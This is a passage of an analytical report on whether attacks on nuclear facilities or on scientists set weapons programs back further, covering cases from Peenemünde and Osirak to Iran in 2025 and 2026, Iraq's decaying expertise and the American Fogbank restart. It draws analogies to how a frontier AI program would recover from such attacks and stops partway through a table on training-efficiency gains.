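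In his history of the centrifuge, R. Scott Kemp found that small teams in several countries had built working centrifuges with little outside help. Iraq, by contrast, got centrifuge technology from West Germany and still had only one working machine in 1990. Kemp's finding suggests that a few competent engineers could replace most of what is lost when an attacker destroys a centrifuge workshop or kills some of its staff. But building one working machine is much easier than building a plant with thousands of them, so Kemp's small teams are a better guide to training a small AI model than a frontier one.

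### How advanced the program is

Iraq's slow recovery may be a poor guide to what a more experienced program could do. In the policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer proposes that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's program is. A state that has only begun its research may find the cost of starting again unacceptable, and may not find anyone willing to sell it the equipment. A state that can already make its own nuclear material will rebuild faster because it has mastered the technology and its leaders have more invested in continuing. She expects mixed results for states between these stages. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and three cases could hardly support a stronger claim.

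The Syrian strike fits the pattern for attacks early in a program. In 2016, nine years after the strike, Braut-Hegghammer was still discussing whether Syria might try to revive its nuclear program, and she doubted that it would succeed. The effect of the attacks in Norway is harder to judge, because the loss of heavy water was only one of several reasons Germany never built a working reactor.

A frontier AI program would rank as advanced on skill alone. But the states that Braut-Hegghammer expects to recover quickly can make everything they need, while an AI program that buys its chips abroad may have the supply problems of a beginner.

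Iran's uranium enrichment program was relatively advanced when the malicious software Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at its Natanz plant, in the best-known case of sabotage by software. Stuxnet came to light in 2010. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*, an opinion article by the defence analyst Dino Garner, cites it as proof that covert disruption can impose costs and delays, but gives no estimate of the delay. The people who knew how to build and run the machines were unharmed, and within a few years Iran had more centrifuges than before.

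### Attacks on the people

In August 1943 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, the German army's rocket research center on the Baltic coast, partly to kill scientists and engineers in their housing. The raid killed the head of engine development, but most of the senior staff survived, and many of the dead were foreign laborers from a nearby camp. Germany moved mass production of the V-2 rocket to an underground factory and first fired the rocket at Paris and London in September 1944.

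The raid undoubtedly delayed the rocket program. But it hit laboratories and workshops as well as housing, and moving production underground also took time, so there is no good way to tell how much of the delay the deaths caused. After the war, with the research center and the German state gone, American forces took many of the surviving engineers to the United States, where they used their know-how to go on building rockets.

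Israel's campaign against German engineers in Egypt is probably the best example of attacks on people helping to end a program. In the early 1960s Israel threatened and attacked engineers who were developing rockets for the Egyptian government. Most had left by the middle of the decade, and Egypt never got a usable long-range missile from the project. But the attacks were not the only cause. West Germany was embarrassed by the affair and encouraged the engineers to take jobs at home, and the rockets had serious guidance problems. The engineers were also foreigners working for pay who could escape the danger by going home, an option a country's own scientists rarely have.

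Similar attacks on people working for Iraq achieved less. Reiter writes that Israeli agents may have been behind the murders of an Egyptian nuclear engineer in Paris and two Iraqi engineers, all working for the Iraqi program. Agents also damaged the cores of Iraq's reactor in France in 1979, before they were delivered. In 1980, Israel's intelligence service allegedly attacked the home and firm of an Italian engineer as a warning to Europeans helping Iraq. Even so, the reactor was nearly ready by June 1981, and Israel evidently did not think these measures had solved its problem.

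Most of the recent killings have been in Iran. Garner's article lists a physicist who died in mysterious circumstances in 2007, then four scientists killed and one wounded between 2010 and 2012. Although he supports such attacks in principle, he judges that these losses "disrupted but did not cripple" the program. Iran kept expanding its enrichment until it accepted limits in a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, so the effect of diplomacy on the schedule is much easier to see than the effect of the killings.

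Garner thinks the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 was "categorically different". Fakhrizadeh had led both Iran's secret weapons effort before 2003 and the organisation that succeeded it, and Garner says he understood how every component fitted together. A few people at an AI laboratory have a similar overall view of its work.

Garner may be right about Fakhrizadeh's importance, but there is little evidence of how his death affected the programme's schedule. The weapons effort he led had ended as a single organised project 17 years earlier. If Iran was not trying to build a bomb in 2020, his death could only have delayed a later attempt, and nobody could observe that delay until the attempt took place. In 2025 Israel killed several scientists who might have succeeded him, so it still considered the remaining expertise dangerous.

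Within a week of the killing, Iran's parliament responded with a law requiring enrichment to 20%, up from less than 5%, and Iran began doing so in January 2021. Enriching natural uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The United States had withdrawn from the 2015 agreement two years before, and Iranian politicians who already wanted more enrichment may have used the killing as their opportunity.

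### Nearly a hundred cases

Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* (2025), an article for general readers, describes data from political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark on nearly 100 instances in which scientists were targeted between 1944 and 2025. They count a scientist as targeted if someone captured, threatened, injured or killed them to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries have targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programs. The United States and Israel have allegedly done so most often, and since 1950 the most frequent targets have worked for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

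The definition covers very different events. Allied and Soviet forces captured German scientists at the end of the war partly to use their expertise, so the captors gained the knowledge that Germany lost. A threat deprives a program of a scientist's knowledge only if the scientist stops working. Deaths are the clearest test of whether losing expertise slows a program, but they are only part of the data. Whitlark put the number of killings at 48 in an earlier talk at Notre Dame, summarised by NDISC, the university's international security center. She remarked that 48 isn't many if killing scientists works, but is a lot if it doesn't.

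Jordan and Whitlark conclude that attacks on scientists may not be effective. Removing an individual's expertise may delay a program, but it is unlikely to destroy one by itself and could make the state want nuclear weapons more. They note that thousands of other scientists may be working in Iran. Their article does not list the cases or say how many months of delay the attacks caused. Jordan's CV at Georgia Tech lists the academic paper, *Targeting the Talent*, as work in progress. Until it is published, other scholars cannot check how they decided whether a program had slowed down. Their conclusion is therefore best treated as the considered opinion of two people who know the cases well.

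*Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (Tobey, 2012), written after five people connected with Iran's nuclear program had been killed or injured, calls the possible advantages of such attacks "modest at best". Tobey thought they might delay a weapons program but not halt it, and that they make it harder for inspectors to monitor a secret one. He also described them as acts of desperation, which governments attempt when they see no military or diplomatic way to remove a mortal threat. One of his examples is an American plan in the Second World War to kidnap or kill a German atomic scientist.

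Tobey's remark about desperation matters for how anyone should read the statistics, since it means that the attacked programs were not typical ones.

### Which programs get attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

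A government that looks that dangerous is probably also more determined than most to get a bomb. Suppose such governments would take 8 years to build one if left alone, and other governments 15. If an attack adds 4 years, the attacked programs will finish in 12, still 3 years before the others. Someone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that attacks speed programs up, although each attack in this example caused a 4-year delay.

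The bias can also make attacks look more effective than they were. Braut-Hegghammer observes that states have struck rivals suspected of developing a nuclear option but have held back from those on the threshold of a weapon. Many early programs fail or fade away without being attacked. Syria might have failed to build a bomb even if Israel had left its reactor alone, so its failure after the strike is weak evidence that the strike worked.

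Attackers also usually combine methods. Iraq's program suffered sabotage in France, murders, an Iranian air raid and the Israeli strike within about two years, and Iran's suffered killings, Stuxnet and economic sanctions in overlapping years. Even a precise measurement of the total delay would not show how much came from the deaths of scientists and how much from damaged equipment.

Some of the cases may not be attacks. When a scientist dies in an apparent accident, observers may suspect an assassination that never happened or miss one that did. If a victim blamed its own engineers for damage caused by secret sabotage, the attack would not appear in any dataset.

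### Comparing the two kinds of attack

Outsiders can estimate a reactor's output, so people who disagree about Osirak can argue in kilograms and years. Writers on the assassinations of scientists, whether or not they favour them, mention "delay" and "disruption" without saying how long. This does not show that the delays were short. Even colleagues find it hard to measure a skilled person's contribution, and an outsider who does not know what a scientist knew cannot say how long a successor needed to learn it.

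The evidence therefore does not show whether attacks on facilities or attacks on scientists have set programs back further. Neither kind seems to have ended a determined state's program by itself. Attacks on people probably had the most effect in Egypt, where the experts were foreigners whom the government could not compel to stay. Supporters of the Osirak strike can plausibly claim a delay of about a decade at most, and only by assuming that inspectors would have noticed nothing.

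## Iran in 2025 and 2026, where buildings and scientists were both attacked

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear plants, weapons laboratories and scientists in June 2025, and again from late February 2026. No earlier nuclear case involved so many sites and experts at once, which makes Iran the largest test of whether a program suffers more from losing buildings or from losing people. The two effects are hard to separate, however, because the attacks hit both together and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

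To build a bomb, Iran would have to enrich uranium to weapons grade and turn it into a working weapon (weaponization). The attacks affected these two kinds of work differently.

### What the two campaigns destroyed

Most of the physical damage in June 2025 was to Iran's enrichment program. David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, estimates in Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026) that Iran had about 22,000 centrifuges before the attacks and has lost most of them. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The institute's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* also lists a centrifuge factory and a heavy water reactor among the damaged sites.

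The attackers also hit the places where Iran stored its weapons know-how. Iran's leaders had planned that storage when they closed the Amad Plan, their organised weapons program, in 2003. The Institute for Science and International Security quotes memoranda from that August and September, which record the program's managers discussing how to hide the work without losing the ability to resume it. They wanted to document everything they had done, keep their best staff, and continue some of the research openly. Much of the open work went to universities, which the Institute thinks would also supply recruits for the secret work.

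In 2025 Israel killed senior staff of Iran's nuclear program and bombed buildings at two universities. According to the Institute, Israel also destroyed a copy of the program's archive in a basement in Tehran, though Al Majalla says only that the building may have held one. Israeli agents had already stolen 110,000 documents from the archive in 2018. If Iran still had a copy in 2025, it had evidently kept backups, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has more.

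The second campaign ran from 28 February 2026 to a truce on 7 April and concentrated on weaponization. Iran International's *US and Israeli strikes hit Iran sites tied to nuclear weapon work* (2026) summarises the Institute's study of satellite images. The Institute counted six to nine nuclear-related sites hit in those weeks, four to seven of them definitely or possibly connected with weaponization. It found no significant new damage to the enrichment plants, which the earlier strikes had wrecked. Over both campaigns, it counted nine to twelve weaponization sites hit.

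These counts are uncertain because satellite images can show a collapsed roof but not what was under it. They also stop at the truce, so they leave out any nuclear sites hit since April. The United States was striking Iran again in July, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

### Who died

The Institute identified 19 people who died in June 2025. Eleven of them are on a list that the Israeli military published, and Iranian media named the other eight.

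All eleven on the Israeli list had worked for SPND, the military research organisation that succeeded the Amad Plan, and six had been senior managers there. Nine had worked on the Amad Plan itself. Six were experts in explosives. Others specialised in computer simulation, measuring test results, missiles or buying equipment abroad. Ten had also held university posts.

The scientists who died are hard to replace because most had learned their trade in a program that closed 22 years before their deaths. A younger engineer could not have had the same experience unless Iran had secretly continued the work. But their average age was about 60, and eight of the eleven were born before 1967, so Iran would soon have had to replace most of them anyway. The harm depends on how much they had already taught their successors, which outsiders do not know.

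The Institute found no evidence linking the other eight to the weapons program, so a death toll is a poor measure of lost expertise. One was an antenna specialist, another was the wife of a man on the Israeli list, and a third reportedly died of his injuries after a building opposite his home exploded.

Sources disagree on how many scientists were killed. Al Majalla gives at least 14, with some estimates approaching 20. *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, a summary of The Telegraph's reporting in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, gives more than 30 researchers. The counts probably differ partly because the sources define "nuclear scientist" differently.

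In 2026 the attackers also targeted more junior scientists. *Before winding down the war*, an April CNN report by Salem and Shalev, describes the funeral of a young scientist who had been a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering until 2017. Little else about the scientist is public. An Israeli security source told the reporters that the targets included scientists, libraries, archives, chemical laboratories and "the ranks that could replace them". Strikes also killed SPND's chairman and its head of research.

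Killing junior staff as well as leaders threatens tacit knowledge more than killing only the leaders. Students may know enough to continue after the senior people die, and surviving senior people can teach others, but a program that loses both has to start again from whatever is in its files. However, the evidence that Israel systematically attacked junior staff consists of one anonymous source and a few individual cases, and nobody seems to have published a list of the dead for 2026 like the Institute's for 2025.

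### Months or many years

Reuters reported in May 2026 that US intelligence agencies' estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed since the previous summer. The agencies estimated three to six months before June 2025 and nine months to a year afterwards, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026).

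Others have given much longer and much shorter estimates. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS two weeks after the American strikes, collected several early ones. The most recent comes from Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than 40 years. In November 2026 he told Israel National News that Iran still had "all the personnel required and all the knowledge".

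| Date | Who | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, as reported by CSIS | A setback of "many years" | Unpublished; Israel had agents inside Iran |
| June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary assessment | A setback of several months | Early intelligence |
| By July 2025 | James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, arms control experts | One weapon within a year | Surviving and new centrifuges, an undeclared plant, existing uranium |
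| April 2026 | Nicole Grajewski of Sciences Po, quoted by Salem and Shalev | One to two years for a rapid weaponization effort, if the war stopped | Existing uranium and accumulated knowledge |
| May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | Nine months to a year to build a weapon | Most of the uranium had survived |
| May 2026 | Institute for Science and International Security | Low chance of success even over one to two years | Satellite images; loss of equipment and staff |
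| November 2026 | Asculai | Perhaps no more than another two or three years' delay | Surviving staff, knowledge and equipment |

People disagree partly because they are estimating different things. CSIS points out that rebuilding Iran's whole nuclear program would take much longer than making one weapon from what remains. Before the attacks, Iran was running more than a hundred cascades (linked sets of centrifuges), each with 160 to 180 machines. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, thought in 2025 that Iran could have a few cascades running again within months. That would fall far short of restoring the industry but might be enough for a first bomb.

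The American figures imply that the attacks of June 2025 caused a fairly short setback of three to nine months, because the time needed rose from between three and six months to between nine and twelve. But these times start from a decision to build a bomb, and US intelligence agencies and the IAEA think Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003. Israel and some experts think it secretly kept parts of the effort going. If Iran had worked steadily on a bomb since the summer of 2025, it should have needed less time by May 2026. The estimate had not changed, which suggests either that Iran made little progress or that the new strikes cancelled its progress.

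*US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that the Institute rejects the American estimate, saying it doesn't fit the visible destruction. Before June 2025, intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb in less than six months, with a high chance that it would work. The Institute now thinks the chance is low even over one to two years.

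The Institute's estimate is partly about odds, and the American one is only about time. Suppose that an attempt takes *T* months and succeeds with probability *q*, and that the program tries again after each failure. The average time until it succeeds is

*T / q*

If each attempt takes six months and works nine times in ten, getting a working bomb takes less than seven months on average. If each takes twelve months and works three times in ten, the average is 40 months. These numbers are illustrations, since the Institute gives no percentages, and the real average would be shorter because people learn from their failures. Still, a loss of skill could delay a working bomb by years while leaving the date of the first attempt almost unchanged.

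Albright said in June 2026 that Iran would need at least a year to try to build a bomb, and would be much less certain of success. His estimate is close to the American one of nine months to a year, so the main disagreement is over whether the bomb would work. Similarly, an AI program that had lost its experienced staff might start a training run on time but end up with a poor model.

Israel and Iran have reasons to exaggerate in opposite directions. Asculai's view deserves some weight because it plays down his own country's success. Former senior intelligence and security officials quoted in Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026) likewise think Iran still has the uranium, advanced centrifuges and expertise to rebuild. But Asculai was mostly discussing the nuclear complex at Isfahan and the program as a whole. He may be right about the engineers who process and enrich uranium even if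 the weaponization effort has lost most of its best people.

### The uranium that survived

Before June 2025 Iran had made about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which the IAEA thinks would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* explains that Iran could quickly enrich it to the weapons-grade level of 90%, and that nearly all of it was in canisters about the size of a scuba tank. The uranium would therefore have been much easier to move than a centrifuge plant.

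This stock largely determines whether the loss of scientists or the loss of plants delays a bomb more. If Iran can recover the stock, it would need only a small fraction of the lost centrifuges to make a first bomb. Weaponization would then probably be the longest remaining job, and the loss of experts could delay it a great deal. If Iran cannot recover the stock, it must first rebuild much of its enrichment industry, which would probably take years. It could train new weapons experts during that time, so the deaths would add little to the total delay.

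The American estimate and Grajewski's both assume that Iran can reach its uranium stock. Grajewski thinks the uranium and Iran's accumulated knowledge would be enough for a simplified bomb, which would presumably need less of the expertise Iran lost when the scientists were killed. Reuters reported that significantly slowing the program may require destroying or removing the uranium.

In April 2026 Grossi thought that most of Iran's highly enriched uranium was still at Isfahan, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief* (2026). The Institute described much of Iran's enriched uranium as "bottled up" in tunnels, where outsiders would more easily notice any attempt to move it. Iran had sealed some of the tunnel entrances.

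The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) describes a restricted IAEA report of 13 November 2026, in which Grossi wrote that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. According to the report, the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its nuclear material in peaceful use. This does not mean that the agency has found evidence of a bomb program. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that Iran had not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the first attack.

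### Lost skill, lost overview and fear

The attacks could have weakened Iran's staff by removing people with rare skills, removing people who knew how the parts of the program fitted together, and giving others a reason not to join.

Albright accepts that bombing cannot destroy knowledge, but says that "know-how certainly can be destroyed". His distinction is close to the one between explicit and tacit knowledge. In Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*, Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, expects Iran to appoint new managers and scientists but to struggle to replace the experience of the dead. He says the full effect on weaponization is still unclear.

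Iranian officials insist that they have plenty of successors, with one claiming that hundreds of scientists could take over. *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, argues that attacks cannot erase knowledge held by institutions. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, said that others could fill their places but acknowledged that it would take time.

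Iran had also prepared for such losses. According to Avaz, Israeli experts say that every key scientist had at least one deputy and that staff worked in groups of two or three. If an attack killed a third of the experts at random, a skill that three of them shared would disappear only about 4% of the time. But Israel chose its targets deliberately, and an attacker who knows who the deputies are can kill them too.

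Deputies are less help with the second kind of loss, because a deputy who works in a group of three can learn a specialist's job without ever seeing how it fits with everyone else's. The Institute for Science and International Security believes that few people understood the whole program, and the six senior managers who died were presumably among them. In the Institute's recorded discussion *X space on Iran December 2025* (2025), Albright emphasised that the deaths had deprived Iran of management experience that is hard to get. The old archive may not help much either, since it describes a program that closed in 2003 and may contain little about later work.

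Fear can affect scientists who were not attacked. During the June 2025 war, Israel threatened a much larger group of scientists over social media and offered rewards to informants. In 2026, the US State Department offered up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work. Lamson thinks successors may be less willing to take part if they expect to become targets. CSIS also expects a secret program to have trouble recruiting, because Israel has shown how deeply its agents have penetrated Iran's security institutions.

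Iran also hanged one of its scientists on charges of helping Israel kill his colleagues, so a recruit now has to fear both a foreign attack and his own government's suspicion. This fear could do harm for longer than the loss of skill. Survivors can pass on what they know within a few years, but people may stay away for as long as they believe the threats.

There is no count of people who refused to join the program or left it because of the attacks. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran strategy branch of Israeli military intelligence, told The Telegraph that the attacks on their colleagues had not weakened the remaining experts' support for the regime. He had little reason to flatter them, but he could not have asked them in person.

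Iran's efforts to protect its surviving scientists may also have done some damage. Most now live in guarded villas in Tehran or on the northern coast, and people with no connection to the nuclear program have taken over their university teaching. The scientists in hiding still have their skills, but they can no longer teach them to a class or spot the most promising students.

### Why the effects cannot be separated

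The killings and the bombing began on the same night in June 2025. In 2026, strikes killed SPND's leaders in the same weeks that other strikes destroyed its laboratories. A surviving engineer who stopped work in March 2026 might have lost his supervisor, his equipment, his confidence in his own safety, or all three. No comparable program lost only one of these.

The second campaign also began only eight months after the first, before anyone could see how far Iran would recover. A bomb or a working enrichment plant would be the best measure of recovery, but Iran keeps inspectors out and denies wanting a bomb, so any delay the attacks caused may be as hard to observe as the one after Fakhrizadeh's death.

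Only two of the eleven scientists on the Israeli list had worked on centrifuges, and their work was theoretical, so most of the people who could build and run an enrichment plant probably survived June 2025. Enrichment is therefore the closest parallel to an AI program that loses its data centers and keeps its staff. Albright said a year later that Iran was "not enriching at all", and in May 2026 the Institute had found no sign of rebuilding at the known plants. The surviving staff evidently did not bring the industry back quickly, but Iran may have seen no point in rebuilding plants that its enemies could bomb again.

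Iran's weaponization effort lost both experts and buildings, yet some work seems to have resumed before the second campaign. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, lists Taleghan 2, a former weapons-testing site near Tehran, as one of two key sites that escaped attack in June 2025. Iran had rebuilt and heavily fortified it by the time a strike hit it in March 2026. The Institute also suspects that a previously unknown complex east of Tehran played a key part in an attempt to restore Iran's weapons capability after June 2025. If so, Iran still had enough experts and managers to continue some of the work within eight months of losing its most senior scientists, though satellite images cannot show how well they were doing it.

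The American estimates may not help separate the effects. They rose after the first campaign, which wrecked the enrichment plants, and stayed the same after the second, which mainly hit weaponization sites and their staff. But the Reuters report suggests that the killings could have set Iran back further than the official estimates show. If analysts worked mainly from the amount of surviving uranium and the number of centrifuges needed to finish enriching it, their estimates would have stayed the same however many weapons designers had died.

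## How expertise fades when the work stops

Experts who survive an attack can still lose their skill if they have nothing to practise on. Iraq's nuclear scientists were in roughly that position for twelve years. Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear program after the 1991 Gulf War, and UN inspectors forced him to destroy or surrender parts of it, but he hoped to use the same scientists again once the UN lifted its sanctions. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of about 1,750, searched the country for weapons and interviewed many of the people who had run Iraq's programs.

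### Iraq's scientists after 1991

The group, led by Charles Duelfer, published its findings in 2004 in the Duelfer report. It judged that Iraq's ability to rebuild a nuclear weapons program had "progressively decayed" after 1991, and it found no concerted effort to restart one.

Saddam had tried to prevent this decay. He ordered his staff to hide documents about the program from the inspectors. This worked until 1995, when his son-in-law, who managed the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. From about 1992 the government moved many nuclear scientists to related jobs in the state arms industry, the Military Industrial Commission. The survey group thought this work helped the scientists keep up their weapons knowledge. The government also barred them from leaving their jobs or the country. In the late 1990s it gave them large pay rises and funded university research.

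Early evidence suggested that these measures had worked. In October 2003 David Kay, who led the group before Duelfer, told Congress that some of the key technical teams had stayed largely intact and were doing work that could have nuclear uses. He cautioned that this was a snapshot after three months (American Rhetoric, *Statement on the Interim Progress Report*, 2003).

A year later Duelfer gave senators a less favorable account of the teams, which appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005). He said a "natural decay" had occurred even though the government had kept these people employed, and that the time Iraq would need to build a bomb had tended to grow while the sanctions lasted. Both men could be right, since a team can stay together for years on other work and still lose the ability to do its original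 job.

The survey group's interviews suggest how the decay happened. A former scientist at Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission said that many colleagues left in 1999 because of poor conditions, and that Saddam then raised salaries and forbade anyone else to leave. Around 2000 Saddam discovered that the commission paid its former nuclear staff less than the arms industry paid its own, and he added a bonus scheme. In 2001 or 2002 he ordered the commission to keep its nuclear scientists together so that their skills would be available for new projects. That order, ten years after the program ended, suggests that the teams had not held together by themselves.

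The equipment had also worn out. A scientist who worked at the commission's main site recalled that by 2001 the machines in its tool workshop were broken or worked badly. The commission ordered new ones, but former employees described them as cheap and likely to break. A former vice president of the commission said the purchase was meant to re-create practical research abilities, not to modernise them. Because physicists cannot practise in a broken workshop, the interviews do not show how much of the decline came from people forgetting and how much from the loss of their tools.

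The key findings do not include a figure for how long the nuclear decline took. Many of the witnesses were also prisoners who feared prosecution, so they had reason to play down what Iraq could still do. But the government had strong reasons to preserve the expertise and unusual power to stop people leaving, and Duelfer still thought it had failed to preserve it.

### Iraq's other weapons programs

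Iraq's other weapons programs lived under the same sanctions and fared differently, which makes them a useful comparison.

| Program | Experts needed, according to Duelfer | What the staff could work on after 1991 | Ability to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Thousands | Related jobs in the arms industry | Declined steadily |
| Chemical | Hundreds, with the top expertise in a few dozen | A civilian chemical industry, which recovered from the mid-1990s | Improved; by 2003, months for one agent and up to two years for others |
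| Biological | Perhaps a couple of dozen | Civilian research that used similar skills | An elementary program within weeks or months |
| Missiles | No figure | Missiles with a range of up to 150 km, which the UN allowed | Work never stopped |

Programs that needed fewer people kept their skill better, as did those whose staff could do similar work legally. Iraq's missile engineers are the clearest example, because the UN let Iraq build short-range missiles, which allowed it to keep them employed and retain most of its factories. They went on to plan missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, although none reached production and only one reportedly got past the design stage. Iraq also brought in Russian engineers, so the progress was not due only to its own staff staying in practice.

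Funding complicates the comparison, because the arms industry's budget rose from about $7.8 million in 1998 to $350 million in 2001, once Iraq had found ways around the sanctions. Iraq also had long experience of making chemical weapons but had never built a nuclear bomb, so its nuclear scientists had less complete skills to preserve.

Former team members could still be dangerous after their teams decayed. Kerr reports in *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* that the investigation's last findings, in April 2005, listed missing Iraqi scientists among the remaining risks. A state can lose an ability when its team scatters, even if each member could still help someone else.

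### Fogbank

The United States had far more money than Iraq and no sanctions to evade, but it had trouble restarting some of its own weapons work. Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The government made it in the 1980s, then stopped production and dismantled the plant, except for a small pilot facility. In 2000 the agency responsible for American warheads, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), began a program to extend the W76's life and needed to make Fogbank again.

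The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, investigated what went wrong. Its report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the agency had kept few records of how it made the material, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left.

NNSA had recognised the risk and planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years of trial production, practise in the pilot facility in the meantime, and develop a substitute material in case Fogbank proved too difficult. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for trials. Work in the pilot facility stopped for lack of money after 2003 and resumed only in 2004. The agency shelved the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, although it had warned against that assumption in its review of an earlier warhead program.

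In March 2007 the agency discovered problems in its final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop the substitute
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby

The last of these sums paid partly for maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

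Los Alamos later explained that Fogbank needed an impurity that had originally been present in one of the starting materials, and that modern purification removed it. This was missing from the records because the original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have told their successors about it either. If the government had kept both the plant and its old supplies, workers could have kept making good Fogbank without knowing about the impurity.

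Sources disagree on how much of the delay came from lost knowledge. In *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation republished, NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the restart. The Center read GAO's findings as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise. GAO noted that the late opening of the plant matched the program's delay almost exactly. According to GAO's status notes on the same recommendations, unrealistic schedules persisted in several later warhead programs, so NNSA programs can evidently run late even without a loss of knowledge.

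The agency had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, about two years after the new plant opened, so its original estimate of two years for relearning was about right. If the plant had opened on time, relearning would probably have fitted into the schedule, but it would still have taken two years for a material that the same organization had made within living memory.

### Weapons designers without tests

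American weapons designers kept their laboratories and salaries after the Cold War, but they lost their main experiment when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, reports that a new American design had needed six tests on average, and a French one up to 22.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did fieldwork among nuclear weapons designers at the Livermore laboratory, found that tests had also been how newcomers became designers. A young physicist helped prepare a device and predict its behavior, then saw whether the prediction was right. Taking part in successive tests gave a designer experience and standing among colleagues. Without tests, newcomers could still learn from older designers and computer models, but they could no longer correct their judgement by seeing how a device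 behaved in a test.

Congress paid for powerful computers and large experimental facilities to fill the gap. Buffett, an Air Force officer writing as a student at the Air War College, doubted that this was enough. She thought neither Livermore's working environment nor its data management encouraged people to pass on tacit knowledge. Her evidence about the designers comes mostly from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews, so it adds little independent support.

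There is also evidence that designers got better at some things without tests. In 2000 Los Alamos could not model the Fogbank substitute well enough to be sure that it would work. By 2007 better simulations had made up for part of the experience the laboratory had lost, so the agency was willing to develop the substitute. It planned to certify the material by the end of 2009.

### What would fade in an idle AI program

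AI researchers would be better able to maintain their skills than the bomb designers were, because they could keep practising on surviving chips, rented machines or data centers in friendly countries. Iraq's missile engineers kept their skills in a similar way, by building the short-range missiles they were allowed. But their designs for longer ranges stayed almost entirely on paper. Likewise, a team that had trained only small models for two years would have no recent experience of faults that appear only in large training runs. Foreign machines could provide that experience only if their owners had spare capacity and were willing to defy the attacker.

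Teams would probably break up faster than Iraq's did. Iraq forbade its scientists to resign, but AI researchers in a free labor market can take another job within weeks, as three founders of Thinking Machines did when they returned to OpenAI together. If, for example, 30% of a laboratory's staff left each year while its data centers were out of action, about 41% would be gone after 18 months. Those who joined another company in the same country would still be using their skills, perhaps on larger models than they could have trained if they had stayed.

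The loss of successors takes longer to matter. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* argues that a weapons complex lasts only if somebody keeps recruiting, training and paying for it. Buffett gives the example of Germany, where the number of nuclear science students fell steeply after the decision to phase out nuclear power, although the country still needed experts until the last plant closed. A two-year pause in AI would lose at most a couple of years' recruits, and students could still learn at universities and other companies. A decline like Germany's would happen only if young people came to believe that the work was dangerous or had no future.

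New equipment would make some of the survivors' skill useless even if they forgot nothing. When Fogbank's makers used a new plant and cleaner ingredients, their old process no longer gave the same result. An AI program that rebuilt with a different type of chip would have to rewrite and retest much of its training software.

### How quickly training methods go out of date

A bomb design from 1990 would still work today, but an AI team that preserved its training recipe perfectly would find it outdated within a year or two. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, and that the true figure probably lay between five and 14 months. If *h* is the halving time and a team learns nothing new for *t* months, it will need

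*2^(t/h)*

times as much compute as an up-to-date team to train an equally good model.

Meta claims that Muse Spark is ten times as efficient as the previous year's Llama 4 Maverick, which implies a much faster rate, with a halving time of about 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Halving time | Extra compute needed after an 18-month standstill |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slow end | 14 months | 2.4 times |
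| Epoch AI, central estimate | 8 months | 4.8 times |
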